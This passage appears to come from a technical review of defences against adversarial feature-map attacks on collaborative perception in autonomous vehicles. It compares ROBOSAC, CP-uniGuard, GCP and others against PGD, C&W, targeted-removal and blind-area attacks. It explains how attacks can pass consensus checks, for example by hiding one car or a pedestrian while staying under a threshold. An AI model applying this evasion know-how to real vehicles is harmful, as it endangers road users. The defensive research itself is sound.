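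Small differences in this table mean little, because the same paper elsewhere reports different scores, 63.5 for the ego vehicle alone and 39.7 for no defence, apparently in the same scene. ROBOSAC's 33.7-point gain over no defence is much larger than that variation. But the 100 consecutive frames show mostly the same cars from nearly the same positions, so they amount to far fewer than 100 separate tests.

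### The comparison with adversarial training

The adversarially trained network came within 2.3 points of ROBOSAC on the attack it was trained on. It also needed less computation, since it uses one fused pass per frame and ROBOSAC averaged 2.67 draws. Under the C&W attack, which it was not trained on, the network's score fell to 43.2, about 21 points below that of a vehicle working alone, while ROBOSAC scored 74.5.

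Li and colleagues conclude that ROBOSAC generalises better, and the 31-point gap is large. But they tested the switch in only one direction and give no result for C&W against an undefended vehicle, so some of the fall could be due to C&W being the stronger attack. *All Vehicles Can Lie* found that C&W did more damage than PGD with all five fusion methods tested, but Hu and colleagues found the opposite when they attacked segmentation.

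A defence trained on some attacks can still work against others. Hu and colleagues trained CP-Guard+ to recognise attacked feature maps without showing it the attack used in the test, and it reached an AP of 71.7 against PGD and 73.9 against C&W. These figures come from a different set-up, so they can't be ranked against the table above, but the loss was much smaller than the one Li and colleagues measured for adversarial training.

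### Why the check carries over to new attacks

PGD and C&W use different methods to search for a change δ that increases the detection error. If the attacker measures that error against the ego-only output, the search pushes the fused output away from the boxes the vehicle will compare it with.

If this explanation is right, an output check should do best against the most destructive attacks, and Hu and colleagues' segmentation results are consistent with this. Their mean IoU (the overlap between predicted and true areas, averaged over the classes) was 40.5 without an attack and 37.1 for the ego vehicle alone.

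| Attack | No defence | CP-uniGuard |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 14.3 | 39.3 |
| FGSM (a single-step attack) | 21.6 | 39.3 |
| C&W | 29.8 | 38.0 |

C&W did the least damage to an undefended vehicle and the most to a defended one. *All Vehicles Can Lie* proposes a defence that also compares output boxes, and when feature maps were fused by averaging, the attack that did more damage without this defence again did less with it. AP under PGD was 16.5 without the defence and 65.4 with it, while under C&W it was 7.5 and 70.6. The defence also handled C&W best with the other four fusion methods, although with one of them a third attack did more damage than C&W without the defence.

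ROBOSAC's results hint that milder attacks get through. An attack changes neither the ego-only output nor the fused output of an honest group, so a perfect check would give the same AP against any attack, apart from random variation. ROBOSAC's AP was 3.4 points lower under C&W than under PGD, and 4.5 points lower at the stricter setting, probably because some contaminated groups passed the check.

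Li and colleagues write that their method "remains unaffected by the type of attacker." They base this on a test of PGD and the basic iterative method (BIM), each run with 10 and with 15 steps, in which AP at IoU 0.5 stayed between 77.5 and 78.3. But the two attacks are similar. In *GLST*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran both with the same number of steps and the same size limit, but started PGD with a random change and BIM with no change.

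### Two attackers and other ways of combining maps

*All Vehicles Can Lie* also tested ROBOSAC on V2X-Sim with five vehicles, two of them malicious. The table gives AP at IoU 0.5. The undefended figures are averages over the PGD, BIM and C&W attacks, and the ROBOSAC figures appear to be too. The ego vehicle alone scored 56.4.

| Fusion method | No attack | No defence | ROBOSAC |
|---|---|---|---|
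| Average | 79.6 | 12.6 | 66.2 |
| Largest value in each cell | 78.6 | 28.9 | 63.6 |
| Sum | 77.9 | 8.9 | 64.1 |
| V2VNet (learned) | 80.7 | 13.7 | 64.1 |
| DiscoNet (learned) | 80.5 | 19.0 | 65.3 |

ROBOSAC scored 7 to 10 points higher than the ego vehicle alone with every method, so its success doesn't depend on plain averaging. But it kept only 32% to 42% of the benefit of collaboration, compared with 78% under PGD in the 2023 test. A vehicle with four teammates, two of them attackers, can find at most two honest collaborators. The threat model is also harsher, because an attacker can corrupt the ego vehicle's own feature map, for example by firing lasers at its LiDAR. ROBOSAC then compares the teammates with a false reference, which it wasn't designed to handle.

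### CP-uniGuard's comparisons

On V2X-Sim, Hu and colleagues report that CP-uniGuard reached an AP of 80.4 under PGD and 80.2 under C&W, compared with 77.9 and 74.5 for ROBOSAC. But every other row in their table, including ROBOSAC's, matches the figures Li and colleagues published in 2023 to the decimal. Li and colleagues averaged the feature maps and allowed the attacker a change of up to 0.5, whereas Hu and colleagues used V2VNet and a limit of 0.1. The table therefore compares the two defences in different systems, and the attack limit for CP-uniGuard was one-fifth of the limit for ROBOSAC.

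CP-uniGuard can also admit all four honest teammates, while ROBOSAC was set to look for three. In the 2023 tests, going from three honest teammates to five added 3.3 points, so a fourth collaborator might account for much of the 2.5-point lead under PGD, but it would not explain the 5.7-point lead under C&W.

Hu and colleagues then tested the defences on real recordings from DAIR-V2X, but the attack was still a computed change to the feature maps.

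| Defence | AP at IoU 0.5 | AP at IoU 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| None, PGD attack | 36.6 | 34.1 |
| ROBOSAC | 42.2 | 40.5 |
| Adversarial training | 50.2 | 47.5 |
| CP-uniGuard | 58.3 | 55.3 |
| No attack | 59.4 | 56.2 |

ROBOSAC recovers only 5.6 of the 22.9 points lost to the attack, and adversarial training beats it by 8 points. This reversal may occur because the ego vehicle has only one teammate in this dataset. If that teammate is the attacker, the best ROBOSAC can do is reject its message and use the ego-only output. An adversarially trained network keeps the message and may still extract useful information from it.

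CP-uniGuard's result is harder to explain. It also has to reject an attacked teammate, and should then score no better than the ego vehicle alone. Hu and colleagues don't report the ego vehicle's score alone, but the dataset's creators reported a gain of about 15% from roadside data. That would put the score at roughly 44 to 52, depending on whether they meant percentage points or a relative gain. CP-uniGuard scored 58.3, well above that range.

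The roadside unit may have added almost nothing in this set-up, and the ego vehicle alone would have scored about 58. In that case, ROBOSAC could also have scored 58 by rejecting every attacked message, so its 42.2 would mean that it let many of them through. Or the attacker may have been active in only some frames. Because the baseline is missing, the test is weak evidence for either defence.

### What real data does to the threshold

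*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) uses the simulated OPV2V dataset and V2X-Real, which was recorded from real vehicles and roadside units. The attacker moves the box of one real car by 0.5 to 2 metres instead of spoiling many detections. In 76% of the 200 V2X-Real cases, the moved box overlapped the intended position with an IoU above 0.5.

When the thresholds were set so that each defence raised a false alarm in 5% of clean cases, ROBOSAC detected at most 5% of the attacks, which is no better than raising alarms at random. Its design would suggest this result, because a car's box moved half a metre sideways still has an IoU of about 0.6 with the original, so the two count as a match at a threshold of 0.5.

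Such small errors can matter when they build up. By shifting a car in the next lane by at most half a metre in each attacked frame, the attacker made it appear to move into the ego vehicle's path. The ego vehicle braked on a clear road in 9 of 12 runs in a driving simulator. Zhang and colleagues propose a defence that compares the senders' feature maps only around each object. It detected at least 96% of the single-frame attacks in simulation and 80.5% on V2X-Real.

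Their most useful result for judging consensus checks on real roads is for another defence, CAD, which compares different vehicles' maps of free and occupied areas. CAD detected 47% to 73% of the attacks in simulation but only 21.5% on V2X-Real. The real maps had to be estimated without reliable map data, and they disagreed even when nobody was attacking. Keeping false alarms at 5% therefore meant allowing more disagreement, so an attacker could change more without being detected.

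ROBOSAC doesn't use occupancy maps, but errors in position and timing could affect its boxes in a similar way. The honest group at the T-junction had a shared fraction of 20/24, or 0.83. If position errors prevented five of the ego vehicle's 20 detections from matching, the two outputs would share 15 vehicles and appear to contain 29 distinct ones, so the shared fraction would drop to 0.52. A vehicle that requires at least 0.7 would reject these honest teammates.

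Lowering the minimum to 0.5 would let them back in and still stop the untargeted attack, which scored 0.16. Real-world noise should therefore weaken the check much less against attacks that spoil many detections than against attacks that make small changes. This is a prediction, because Zhang and colleagues did not test the first kind of attack.

### An attacker that allows for the check

The PGD, BIM and C&W attackers in these tests do as much damage as they can without accounting for ROBOSAC. An attacker that knew about ROBOSAC could search for the most damaging attack that still passes the check. Since it knows the shared network and the ego vehicle's viewpoint, it could estimate the ego-only output and add a penalty to its search whenever the matching score fell below the minimum.

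Suppose the minimum shared fraction is 0.7, the ego vehicle detects 20 vehicles alone, and the honest members of the group would add four more. The attacker could suppress those four and six of the 20. The fused output would contain 14 vehicles, all among the ego vehicle's 20, so the score would be 14/20, or exactly 0.7. The ego vehicle would accept the group and lose six vehicles that its own sensors had found.

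Random sampling makes this harder because the attacker doesn't know which teammates will share its group. But with five teammates and groups of three, the attacker can appear in only six groups, so it could look for a change that works reasonably well in all of them. Neither Li and colleagues nor Hu and colleagues tested such an attack, so it is unknown whether the attacker could find such a change within a tenth of a second.

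He and colleagues came closer by using Pretend Benign, an existing attack that largely preserves the objects the ego vehicle detects with high confidence, but hides those it detects with low confidence and adds false ones where it has little evidence. They compared their own defence, GLST, with ROBOSAC and LUCIA on OPV2V. With four attackers, GLST kept an AP of 69 at a lenient IoU of 0.3. They report severe losses for existing defences that rely on a single signal, and they include ROBOSAC in that group.

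They attribute such losses to attackers whose feature maps resemble each other and so look trustworthy. That can't explain ROBOSAC's losses, because ROBOSAC never compares teammates with each other. A shortage of honest teammates is a more likely cause. OPV2V frames have at most seven vehicles, so four attackers leave the ego vehicle with at most two honest teammates, and even a perfect check would often have to fall back on the ego-only output.

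## Why does the removal of a single object pass the check?

At the T-junction, the ego vehicle detects 20 vehicles with its own sensors. Suppose an attacker in the group hides one of them, a car about to cross the ego vehicle's path, and changes nothing else. If the group adds no new vehicles, the shared fraction falls from 20/20 to 19/20, or 0.95. An honest group that finds eight new vehicles scores 20/28, or 0.71. No single threshold on the whole scene can reject the attacked group and accept the honest one, because the first requires a minimum score above 0.95 and the second requires a minimum of 0.71 or lower.

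The shared fraction is almost the same whether a vehicle is lost or gained. Losing one of 20 vehicles gives 19/20, or 0.950, and finding one extra gives 20/21, or 0.952. Honest teammates often find several new vehicles, so their help lowers the score more than the attack does. A group that hides one vehicle and adds four scores 19/24, or 0.79, which is higher than the 20/28, or 0.71, of an honest group that adds eight.

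Removing one vehicle lowers the agreement score more when the ego vehicle detects fewer vehicles. With a minimum score of 0.7, though, the removal fails the check by itself only if the ego vehicle detects three or fewer. The simulated OPV2V dataset has about 20 labelled vehicles per frame.

A score that counts only the ego vehicle's own boxes does better in principle. It is 0.95 after the removal and 1.00 for an honest group, so a minimum of 0.97 would separate them. But this works only if honest groups never lose one of the ego vehicle's boxes, and the thresholds in use are much lower. The self-adjusting threshold for CCLoss, for example, settled at about 0.4.

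Later researchers have measured how often the subtle attacks that Li and colleagues foresaw in 2023 get through.

### Tests of targeted removal

Wang and colleagues tested ROBOSAC on OPV2V scenes with two to five vehicles, one of them an attacker, using the learned fusion methods AttFusion, CoAlign, Where2comm and V2VAM. In each frame they picked a random object as the target and noted whether it was in the victim's line of sight. They used a lenient standard, counting the defence as successful if any box in the final output overlapped the target at all.

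The table gives their results. The first column and both AP columns are for targets in sight. AP is measured at an IoU threshold of 0.5, and was between 0.91 and 0.93 without an attack.

| Fusion method | Attack succeeds, no defence | Target kept with ROBOSAC, in sight | Target kept with ROBOSAC, out of sight | AP, no defence | AP, ROBOSAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttFusion | 99.6% | 3.7% | 1.5% | 0.90 | 0.89 |
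| CoAlign | 99.1% | 3.2% | 1.5% | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| V2VAM | 97.4% | 7.1% | 2.4% | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Where2comm | 78.2% | 81.7% | 41.2% | 0.20 | 0.71 |

With three of the four methods, ROBOSAC was little better than no defence, even for objects that the ego vehicle's own sensors could detect. A researcher who reported only the high AP of 0.89 would conclude that the vehicle was safe, because AP averages over all the vehicles and one missing vehicle barely changes it. One missing vehicle also barely changes the matching score.

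Where2comm is the exception because the attack also damaged much of the rest of the output, cutting AP from 0.91 to 0.20. The check can detect damage on that scale.

Mass removal was also easy to detect. Without a defence, the attack eliminated 94% to 100% of objects, depending on the fusion method. With ROBOSAC the vehicle missed 6% to 13%, compared with 2% to 4% when nobody attacked. (This measure only compares the number of boxes with the number of real objects, so a phantom can offset a missed vehicle.)

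### Was the attacker in every draw?

The lowest success rates in the table are suspicious, because even a check that accepted every group should have done better. If the ego vehicle has three teammates and one is an attacker, ROBOSAC's formula gives groups of two, using the true attacker ratio and the budget of ten draws that Wang and colleagues allowed. One of the three possible groups is clean, so a vehicle that accepted its first draw would leave out the attacker in a third of frames. That share would be half with two teammates and a quarter with four. Frames with a single teammate are the only ones with no clean group.

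The mass removal results are similarly puzzling. With AttFusion, ROBOSAC's AP was 0.71, while LUCIA reached 0.84 by ignoring the attacker and keeping everyone else. Ten draws should nearly always have been enough for ROBOSAC to find the same honest teammates, but its AP was closer to the 0.68 that a vehicle achieved alone on this dataset in tests by Xu and colleagues, which used a different set-up.

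Both results would make sense if every draw included the attacker. The ego vehicle would then accept contaminated groups under targeted removal and fall back on its own sensors under mass removal. This could happen if the software counted the ego vehicle when computing the attacker ratio. In a scene with four vehicles, the ratio would be 1/4 instead of 1/3, and the formula would draw all three teammates every time. The description of the set-up doesn't give the group size, so this is a guess. It also fits poorly with the 41.2% of out-of-sight targets kept with Where2comm, which is more than a vehicle should manage alone.

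If the guess is right, the experiment is still good evidence that the check accepts a group containing an attacker who hides one object, but it overstates how often the whole procedure fails. With the intended group sizes, random selection alone would exclude the attacker in a quarter to half of the frames with three to five vehicles.

### Detection follows damage

In *Learning Mutual View Information Graph for Adaptive Adversarial Collaborative Perception*, Tao, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared several attacks using the Adv-OPV2V benchmark, which has 300 removal scenarios and 300 insertion scenarios, each with ten consecutive frames and three to five vehicles. They define defence success as the percentage of attacks that the defender correctly identifies and neutralises. They also report how many malicious transmissions the defender flags and how many honest ones it flags by mistake.

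The next table shows the results for ROBOSAC. The targeted removal and insertion use the method that Zhang, Jin and colleagues published in 2023.

| Attack | Change in AP without defence | Defence success | Malicious transmissions flagged | Honest transmissions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | −62.7 points | 100% | 100% | 1.9% |
| Untargeted, mainly in the victim's blind areas | −16.7 points | 23.0% | 13.7% | 1.8% |
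| Removal of one object | −3.6 points | 14.2% | 7.2% | 1.6% |
| Insertion of one object | −1.9 points | 12.0% | 6.3% | 1.4% |

The less an attack lowers AP, the less often ROBOSAC stops it. The second row is perhaps the most worrying, because an attack that lowers the vehicle's AP by almost 17 points still succeeds more than three times out of four.

CP-Guard, which uses a score based on the ego vehicle's own results, stopped 21.4% of the removals. That is better than ROBOSAC, but the improvement is much smaller than one might expect a strict threshold to allow, given the difference between 0.95 and 1.00.

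ROBOSAC's check is so weak that a more sophisticated attack gains little. Tao and colleagues designed a new attack that adapts to the defence, and ROBOSAC stopped 12.2% of its removals and 14.8% of its insertions, about the same as for the older method. Adding honest vehicles did not help much either. ROBOSAC stopped the new insertion attack 13.6% of the time with one honest vehicle and 14.9% with three. It compares the fused output only with the ego-only output, so it cannot use additional honest teammates to confirm that an object is missing or false.

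The fusion method made little difference in these tests. The defence succeeded against the new insertion attack 15.2% of the time with Where2comm and 14.8% with AttFusion. This suggests that ROBOSAC did well with Where2comm in the earlier experiment because the attack was clumsy, not because of the fusion method.

When the older removal attack persisted for three frames, defence success rose to 39.2% for ROBOSAC+, a variant that also checks whether objects are consistent from one frame to the next. However, the share of malicious transmissions it flagged rose only from 7.2% to 8.3%, while the share of honest transmissions it flagged roughly doubled, from 1.6% to 3.4%. Much of the improvement in defence success may come from having more chances to catch the attack. If frames were independent, a defence that catches an attack 14.2% of the time in a single frame would catch it at least once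 in three frames 37% of the time.

Tests in two other papers agree with these results. *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that its defence detected single-object insertions up to 96.4 percentage points more often than ROBOSAC, so ROBOSAC caught at most 3.6% of them in the test with the largest gap. *Pretend Benign* (Lin, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports a stealthy attack that gets past leading defences on the OPV2V and V2XSet datasets.

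These researchers were all proposing a new attack or a rival defence and had reason to show ROBOSAC at its worst, so the exact percentages may overstate its weakness. But the low success rates match the arithmetic, and ROBOSAC performed well in the same studies when the attack did widespread damage.

### What repeated draws do to a weak check

ROBOSAC accepts the first group that passes, so its safety depends on how often a contaminated group passes before a clean one does. With one attacker among five teammates and groups of three, 40% of the possible groups are clean. Suppose, for illustration, that the check rejects 2% of clean groups and passes 93% of contaminated ones. These rates are close to those Tao and colleagues measured for single transmissions, but the rates for whole groups may differ.

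1. A draw produces a clean group that passes with probability 0.40 × 0.98, or 0.392.
2. It produces a contaminated group that passes with probability 0.60 × 0.93, or 0.558.
3. The first accepted group is therefore contaminated with probability 0.558 / (0.392 + 0.558), or 59%.

A vehicle that picked three teammates at random, without any check, would include the attacker 60% of the time. The check is almost worthless here, even though it rarely rejects honest groups.

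The table repeats the calculation for better checks, still assuming that they reject 2% of clean groups.

| Contaminated groups that pass | Accepted groups that are contaminated | Average draws |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 2.5 |
| 5% | 7% | 2.4 |
| 20% | 23% | 2.0 |
| 50% | 43% | 1.4 |
| 93% | 59% | 1.1 |

Even at a miss rate of 5%, 7% of accepted groups are contaminated, because each contaminated draw gives the attack another chance.

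The last column can mislead anyone monitoring the system. A weak check looks fast and reliable because the vehicle finds an acceptable group at or near the first attempt and rarely has to fall back on its own sensors. Under a targeted removal, the vehicle could reach agreement within its budget in close to 100% of frames.

### How long the object stays hidden

The consequences depend on whether the ego vehicle keeps the same group. In a static team, it does. If that group includes the attacker, which happens 59% of the time in the illustration, the attacker can hide the same car for as long as it likes. Liu and colleagues simulated an unprotected left turn in which an oncoming vehicle was continuously missing from the victim's obstacle data, and the simulation ended in a collision.

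In a dynamic team, the hidden car reappears in every frame where the accepted group is clean. Software that tracks objects over time can use these detections. Liu and colleagues cite a tracker that deletes an established object only after two seconds of consecutive missed detections (60 frames at 30 frames per second). At ten frames per second, two seconds is 20 frames, and the chance of accepting a contaminated group in all 20 is about 1 in 40,000.

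This protection comes almost entirely from the random choice of teammates, not from the check. A vehicle that chose teammates at random without running the check would have a chance of about 1 in 27,000. The protection also doesn't help much with a car that has just come into view, because trackers usually wait for several detections before they accept a new object.

### An alarm for vanished objects

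The obvious fix is to stop averaging over the scene and reject any group whose fused output lacks an object that the ego vehicle detects on its own. At the T-junction, the ego vehicle would reject the group because of the missing car, whether the group had added no vehicles or eight.

The alarm can also reject honest groups, because some of the ego vehicle's own detections are false and honest teammates help correct them. Suppose the ego-only output contains the 20 real vehicles and two false detections, such as a bush and a roadside bin mistaken for cars. Wang and colleagues found roughly two false boxes per frame in fused outputs on OPV2V without an attack, though a vehicle working alone could produce more or fewer. If honest teammates have an even chance of removing each false box, at least one disappears in 75% of cases, and the alarm rejects the group even though it improved the result.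 Drawing another group might not help, because its members may correct the same mistake.

Real vehicles can also cause false alarms. A distant car that the detector barely recognises may disappear when the ego vehicle combines its feature map with others. The alarm tests every object separately, so false alarms become more common as traffic increases. If each of the 20 real vehicles has a 1% chance of disappearing, at least one will disappear in 18% of honest groups. To keep these false alarms below 5%, each vehicle would have to disappear by mistake less than once in about 390 frames.

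Liu and colleagues measured when a single vehicle makes such errors on OPV2V, counting both false boxes and missed objects. Most errors were more than 50 metres away, and most were brief. An attacker who wants to cause a crash has to hide a nearby object, usually for many frames. The ego vehicle could therefore limit the alarm to nearby objects that remain missing.

Waiting longer isn't enough if the vehicle pools a teammate's reports on all objects. A teammate that reports 19 vehicles correctly and hides one is right 95% of the time, whether over one frame or a thousand. Liu and colleagues call this evidence dilution, and avoid it by keeping a separate running total for each teammate and object pair. The total rises when the teammate fails to report the object and falls, but never below zero, when the teammate reports it.

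A vehicle could use the same kind of total to watch its fused output. Suppose a nearby object normally disappears by mistake in 5% of frames, and the vehicle wants to detect a rate of 50%:

1. **When the object is missing,** the vehicle adds ln(0.50 / 0.05), or 2.3, to the total for that object.
2. **When the object is present,** it adds ln(0.50 / 0.95), or −0.64.
3. **When the total reaches a limit,** here 6, it raises the alarm.

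After a single missed detection, the total returns to zero in four normal frames, while three misses in a row raise it to 6.9 and trigger the alarm. If the object is missing in 59% of frames, as in the repeated-draws illustration, the total grows by about 1.1 per frame and reaches the limit after roughly six frames. At ten frames per second, that takes 0.6 seconds, and a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 8 metres in that time. A lower limit would shorten the delay but cause more false alarms. In Liu and colleagues' system, reaching the limit only starts a closer examination, so a false alarm doesn't immediately exclude an honest teammate.

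The alarm shows which object has vanished but not which teammate hid it. ROBOSAC would need a record of past groups to identify that teammate, and Algorithm 1 doesn't keep one. If the record showed that the object disappears only when teammate 4 is in the group, the ego vehicle would have good reason to exclude that teammate and keep the others.

The ego vehicle could also put the missing box back into the fused output without rejecting any collaborator. This would stop an attacker from removing any object that the ego vehicle detects itself. It would also keep all of the ego vehicle's false detections, and one in the lane ahead could cause needless braking. The tradeoff might be worthwhile for nearby objects, where single-vehicle errors are less common.

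### When a sensitive alarm blames the wrong vehicle

A more sensitive check gives attackers another way to cause harm. In *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied physical objects that some honest vehicles detect and others miss because their viewpoints differ. No vehicle in these tests sends false data, but the defence attributes the disagreement to an honest vehicle and reduces or removes its influence. This happened in up to 87.8% of scenarios across the defences tested on OPV2V and the real recordings in V2X-Real, and AP fell by up to 6 points.

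ROBOSAC was analysed separately because it compares the whole scene, so a disagreement about one object may not be enough to fail the check. This insensitivity lets a targeted removal pass, but it also protects honest teammates from being blamed for a single odd result. A per-object alarm would remove some of that protection. If the ego vehicle detected a deceptive object and its honest teammates did not, their messages could make the object's bounding box disappear from the fused output, and the ego vehicle would reject one honest group after another.

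Liu and colleagues propose that each vehicle mark the regions where its own perception is uncertain, so that the defence ignores those regions when checking other vehicles. This reduced the success of their attack by 35% to 100%. But the defence then gets no evidence of real attacks in those regions, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that disagreement caused by an attack can still be hard to distinguish from disagreement caused by uncertain perception.

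Even a well-tuned alarm would catch only objects that disappear. The 2026 attack by Zhang and colleagues instead moved cars by up to two metres. They chose small shifts partly because a victim can easily cross-check the removal of a nearby object in plain view. The alarm would miss these shifts, as ROBOSAC's own check does. It would also miss the removal of the pedestrian behind the delivery van, because the ego-only output never contained her.

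## What happens where the vehicle cannot see for itself?

The ego vehicle most needs its teammates' data for areas its own sensors can't see, such as the space behind the delivery van. The consensus check has nothing to compare that data with, because the ego-only output shows nothing there. As a result, the ego-only and collaborative outputs disagree when honest teammates report a hidden object, but agree when an attacker suppresses it.

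Suppose an honest group at the T-junction confirms the 20 vehicles the ego vehicle detected and adds the pedestrian and four more vehicles from around the corner. An attacker could delete the pedestrian from the fused output, or leave her in and add a false car behind a truck.

| Fused output | Share of ego boxes matched | Shared fraction |
|---|---|---|
| Honest group | 20/20 = 1.00 | 20/25 = 0.80 |
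| Pedestrian deleted | 20/20 = 1.00 | 20/24 = 0.83 |
| All five hidden objects deleted | 20/20 = 1.00 | 20/20 = 1.00 |
| False car added behind the truck | 20/20 = 1.00 | 20/26 = 0.77 |

Deleting the pedestrian raises the shared fraction, so any minimum score that rejects the attacked output also rejects the honest one. Adding the false car lowers the fraction, as adding a real car would, but with a minimum of 0.7 the attacker could add three false cars before the group failed the check. A score based only on the ego vehicle's boxes stays at 1.00 in all these cases.

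Without the pedestrian's box, the ego vehicle has no more information about the space behind the van than it would have alone. The deletion is most dangerous if the driving software treats an empty patch in the fused output as proof that the road is clear. Zhang and colleagues argue that attacks in blind spots are hard to detect but usually do little harm, because the affected objects tend to be distant, often several lanes away. A pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van is an exception.

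### Attacks confined to blind areas

*GCP* tested an attack that concentrates its damage where the victim sees poorly. The tests used V2VNet's learned fusion on V2X-Sim, with five vehicles and a roadside unit. Two agents were attackers and a quarter of all messages were malicious, so each attacker was active in about three-quarters of the frames. A heavier version had three attackers, and half of all messages were malicious. The table gives AP at an IoU of 0.5 unless stated otherwise.

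| Defence | PGD attack | Blind-area attack | Blind-area attack, IoU 0.7 | Heavier blind-area attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCP | 77.5 | 76.6 | 75.6 | 70.2 |
| Voting on shared boxes | 71.2 | 70.4 | 68.0 | 64.5 |
| ROBOSAC | 73.3 | 68.1 | 64.8 | 60.1 |
| CP-Guard | 76.5 | 67.2 | 63.9 | 63.6 |
| MADE | 77.1 | 64.0 | 54.5 | 51.9 |
| None | 36.7 | 54.8 | 45.1 | 35.6 |
| Ego vehicle alone | 64.1 | 64.1 | 62.0 | 64.1 |
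| No attack | 80.5 | 80.5 | 78.7 | 80.5 |

The blind-area attack does less damage than PGD to an undefended vehicle, but more to one defended by ROBOSAC. ROBOSAC keeps 56% of the benefit of collaboration under PGD and about a quarter under the blind-area attack, which fits the low success rate that Tao and colleagues later measured.

Under the heavier attack, ROBOSAC scores four points lower than the ego vehicle does without its teammates. This is strong evidence that contaminated groups passed the check. If the check had rejected all of them, the vehicle would at worst have used its ego-only output, and the score would not have fallen this far.

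ROBOSAC also ran faster under the blind-area attack, at 44.6 frames per second compared with 27.1 under PGD. The vehicle accepting contaminated groups after fewer draws could explain this, but MADE and GCP also ran faster, so early acceptance may not be the whole explanation.

MADE's score drops the most, perhaps because it keeps every teammate that passes, while ROBOSAC's random groups sometimes leave out an attacker by chance. CP-Guard's position is less certain because *GCP* lists its AP as 67.8 in one table and 72.2 in another, for what appear to be the same settings.

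### Weighing agreement by region and over time

The GCP defence checks each teammate separately:

1. **Weigh disagreement by region.** The ego vehicle fuses its own map with one teammate's and pairs the resulting boxes with its own. It calculates a mismatch cost for each pair, as in CCLoss but without the final division. It then multiplies the cost by a number from 0 to 1 that reflects how confidently it can detect objects in that part of the road.
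2. **Trace doubtful objects back in time.** For each box that the ego vehicle detected weakly or not at all, it looks for the same object in the previous five frames. A small neural network trained on normal traffic tries to reproduce the object's path. A large error suggests unnatural movement, and a box without a traceable path incurs a fixed penalty.
3. **Combine the results.** The vehicle adds the two scores, using learned weights, and compares the total with a calibration set of normal scores. If 3 of 389 normal scores are at least as high, the p-value is (3 + 1) / (389 + 1), or about 0.01.
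4. **Judge the teammates together.** The vehicle ranks the p-values from lowest to highest and compares the j-th of m values with αj/m. It finds the last value that is within its limit, then excludes that teammate and all those ranked before it. Statisticians call this the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. *Malicious Agent Detection for Robust Multi-Agent Collaborative Perception* (2023), which introduced MADE, uses it too.

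The first step protects honest teammates that report hidden objects. Suppose a car in plain view disappears. The ego vehicle had detected it with a confidence of 0.9, and its confidence in that region is also 0.9, so with φ = 1 the weighted cost is 1.9 × 0.9, or 1.71. If a teammate instead adds a car behind the truck, where the ego vehicle's confidence is only 0.05, the cost is 1 × 0.05, or 0.05. The formula doesn't specify the weight for an extra box, so this example uses the ego vehicle's confidence at the box's location. The cost is the same whether the added car is real or false, so GCP relies on the second step to distinguish them.

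The second step can help against a false car that jumps about or appears from nowhere. It helps much less when the attacker deletes the pedestrian, because there is no box to trace. If the attacker deletes her only in some frames, her path has a gap when she reappears, and the step may penalize a truthful message. It can also penalize an honest teammate for reporting a pedestrian who has just come into that teammate's view.

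The two steps work better together than either does alone. Under the blind-area attack, AP was 69.2 with only the regional comparison, 66.0 with only the motion check, and 76.6 with both. The full defence scored 8.5 points higher than ROBOSAC. It takes about 26 milliseconds per frame, 21 of them for the network that reproduces the paths.

*GCP* claims an improvement of up to 34.69% in AP at an IoU of 0.5 under intense blind-area attacks. This may be a relative gain, since GCP's scores under the heavier attack are 29% to 37% higher than MADE's. It can't be a percentage-point lead over another defence, because the largest in the paper's results is 18.7 points, over MADE. GCP's largest lead over ROBOSAC is 11.0 points, or 19%. Against the PGD, C&W and BIM attacks, GCP leads MADE by less than one point.

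The defence also lowers AP when nobody attacks, from 80.5 to 78.4, although *GCP* describes the two scores as matching. The setting α = 0.36 may partly explain the drop. The procedure is meant to keep the expected share of honest vehicles among its exclusions below α. If every teammate is honest, every exclusion is a mistake, so this setting allows at least one mistake in up to 36% of checks.

The researchers checked that setting on samples from V2X-Sim's scene 8. Their scores for the ego vehicle alone match those Li and colleagues reported for that scene, so the researchers may have tuned and tested the defence on the same scene.

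### When no honest vehicle can see the place

Suppose only teammate 4 can see behind the truck, and it reports a car there. If teammate 4 is an attacker whose report stays consistent over time, the ego vehicle may receive exactly the same messages as it would from an honest teammate reporting a real car, and then no calculation on those messages can distinguish the two cases.

Liu and colleagues propose a trust system that judges a report by the evidence from other agents. The judgment has a weight proportional to |2q − 1|, where q is the other agents' combined support for the object's existence. Without other observers, q stays at 0.5 and the weight is zero. With a single honest observer, the ego vehicle may receive two conflicting reports from agents with equally good records and have no way to decide between them.

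Counting the suspect's own reports as evidence doesn't help. When Liu and colleagues did this in a test with shared boxes, detection of single false objects fell from 100% to 0% at the same threshold.

An attacker can also claim that the pedestrian is outside its field of view. Liu and colleagues exclude this from their threat model because the attacker is withholding information, not sending a false observation. If the attacker is the only vehicle that can see her, identifying the attacker won't restore her to the fused output.

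Hu and colleagues list coordinated false objects in a blind spot as the first of three limits of CP-uniGuard. To address it, they propose checking whether an object moves plausibly over several frames, much as GCP does. *GCP* tested two attackers that coordinated their messages, and AP under the blind-area attack fell only from 76.6 to 74.3. It also reports stopping 84.5% of attacks that inserted ghost vehicles, but the ghosts were often sparse and intermittent. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker might evade the defence with a false path that changes slowly and consistently. Faking a parked car would be even simpler, because the attacker would only have to keep it in the same place.

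The second limit is that an attacker can stay just within the threshold. Hu and colleagues suggest randomising the check, but this would also affect honest teammates. Suppose the vehicle picks a minimum score between 0.65 and 0.75 at random for each frame. An attacked group that scores 0.71 has a 40% chance of failing in each frame and a 92% chance of failing at least once in five. But an honest group with the same score fails just as often, and under the shared fraction, honest groups that find many hidden vehicles get such scores. Long-term monitoring, their other suggested remedy, has the same problem if an honest teammate regularly contributes a lot.

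### When the ego vehicle is at fault

Hu and colleagues list failure of the ego vehicle's own sensors as the third limit. Suppose dirt on the LiDAR cuts the ego vehicle's detections from 20 vehicles to eight, while honest teammates provide enough data to detect 24. The shared fraction is 8/24, or 0.33, so an ego vehicle that requires 0.7 rejects the group. It relies on its own eight detections and misses the other 16 vehicles.

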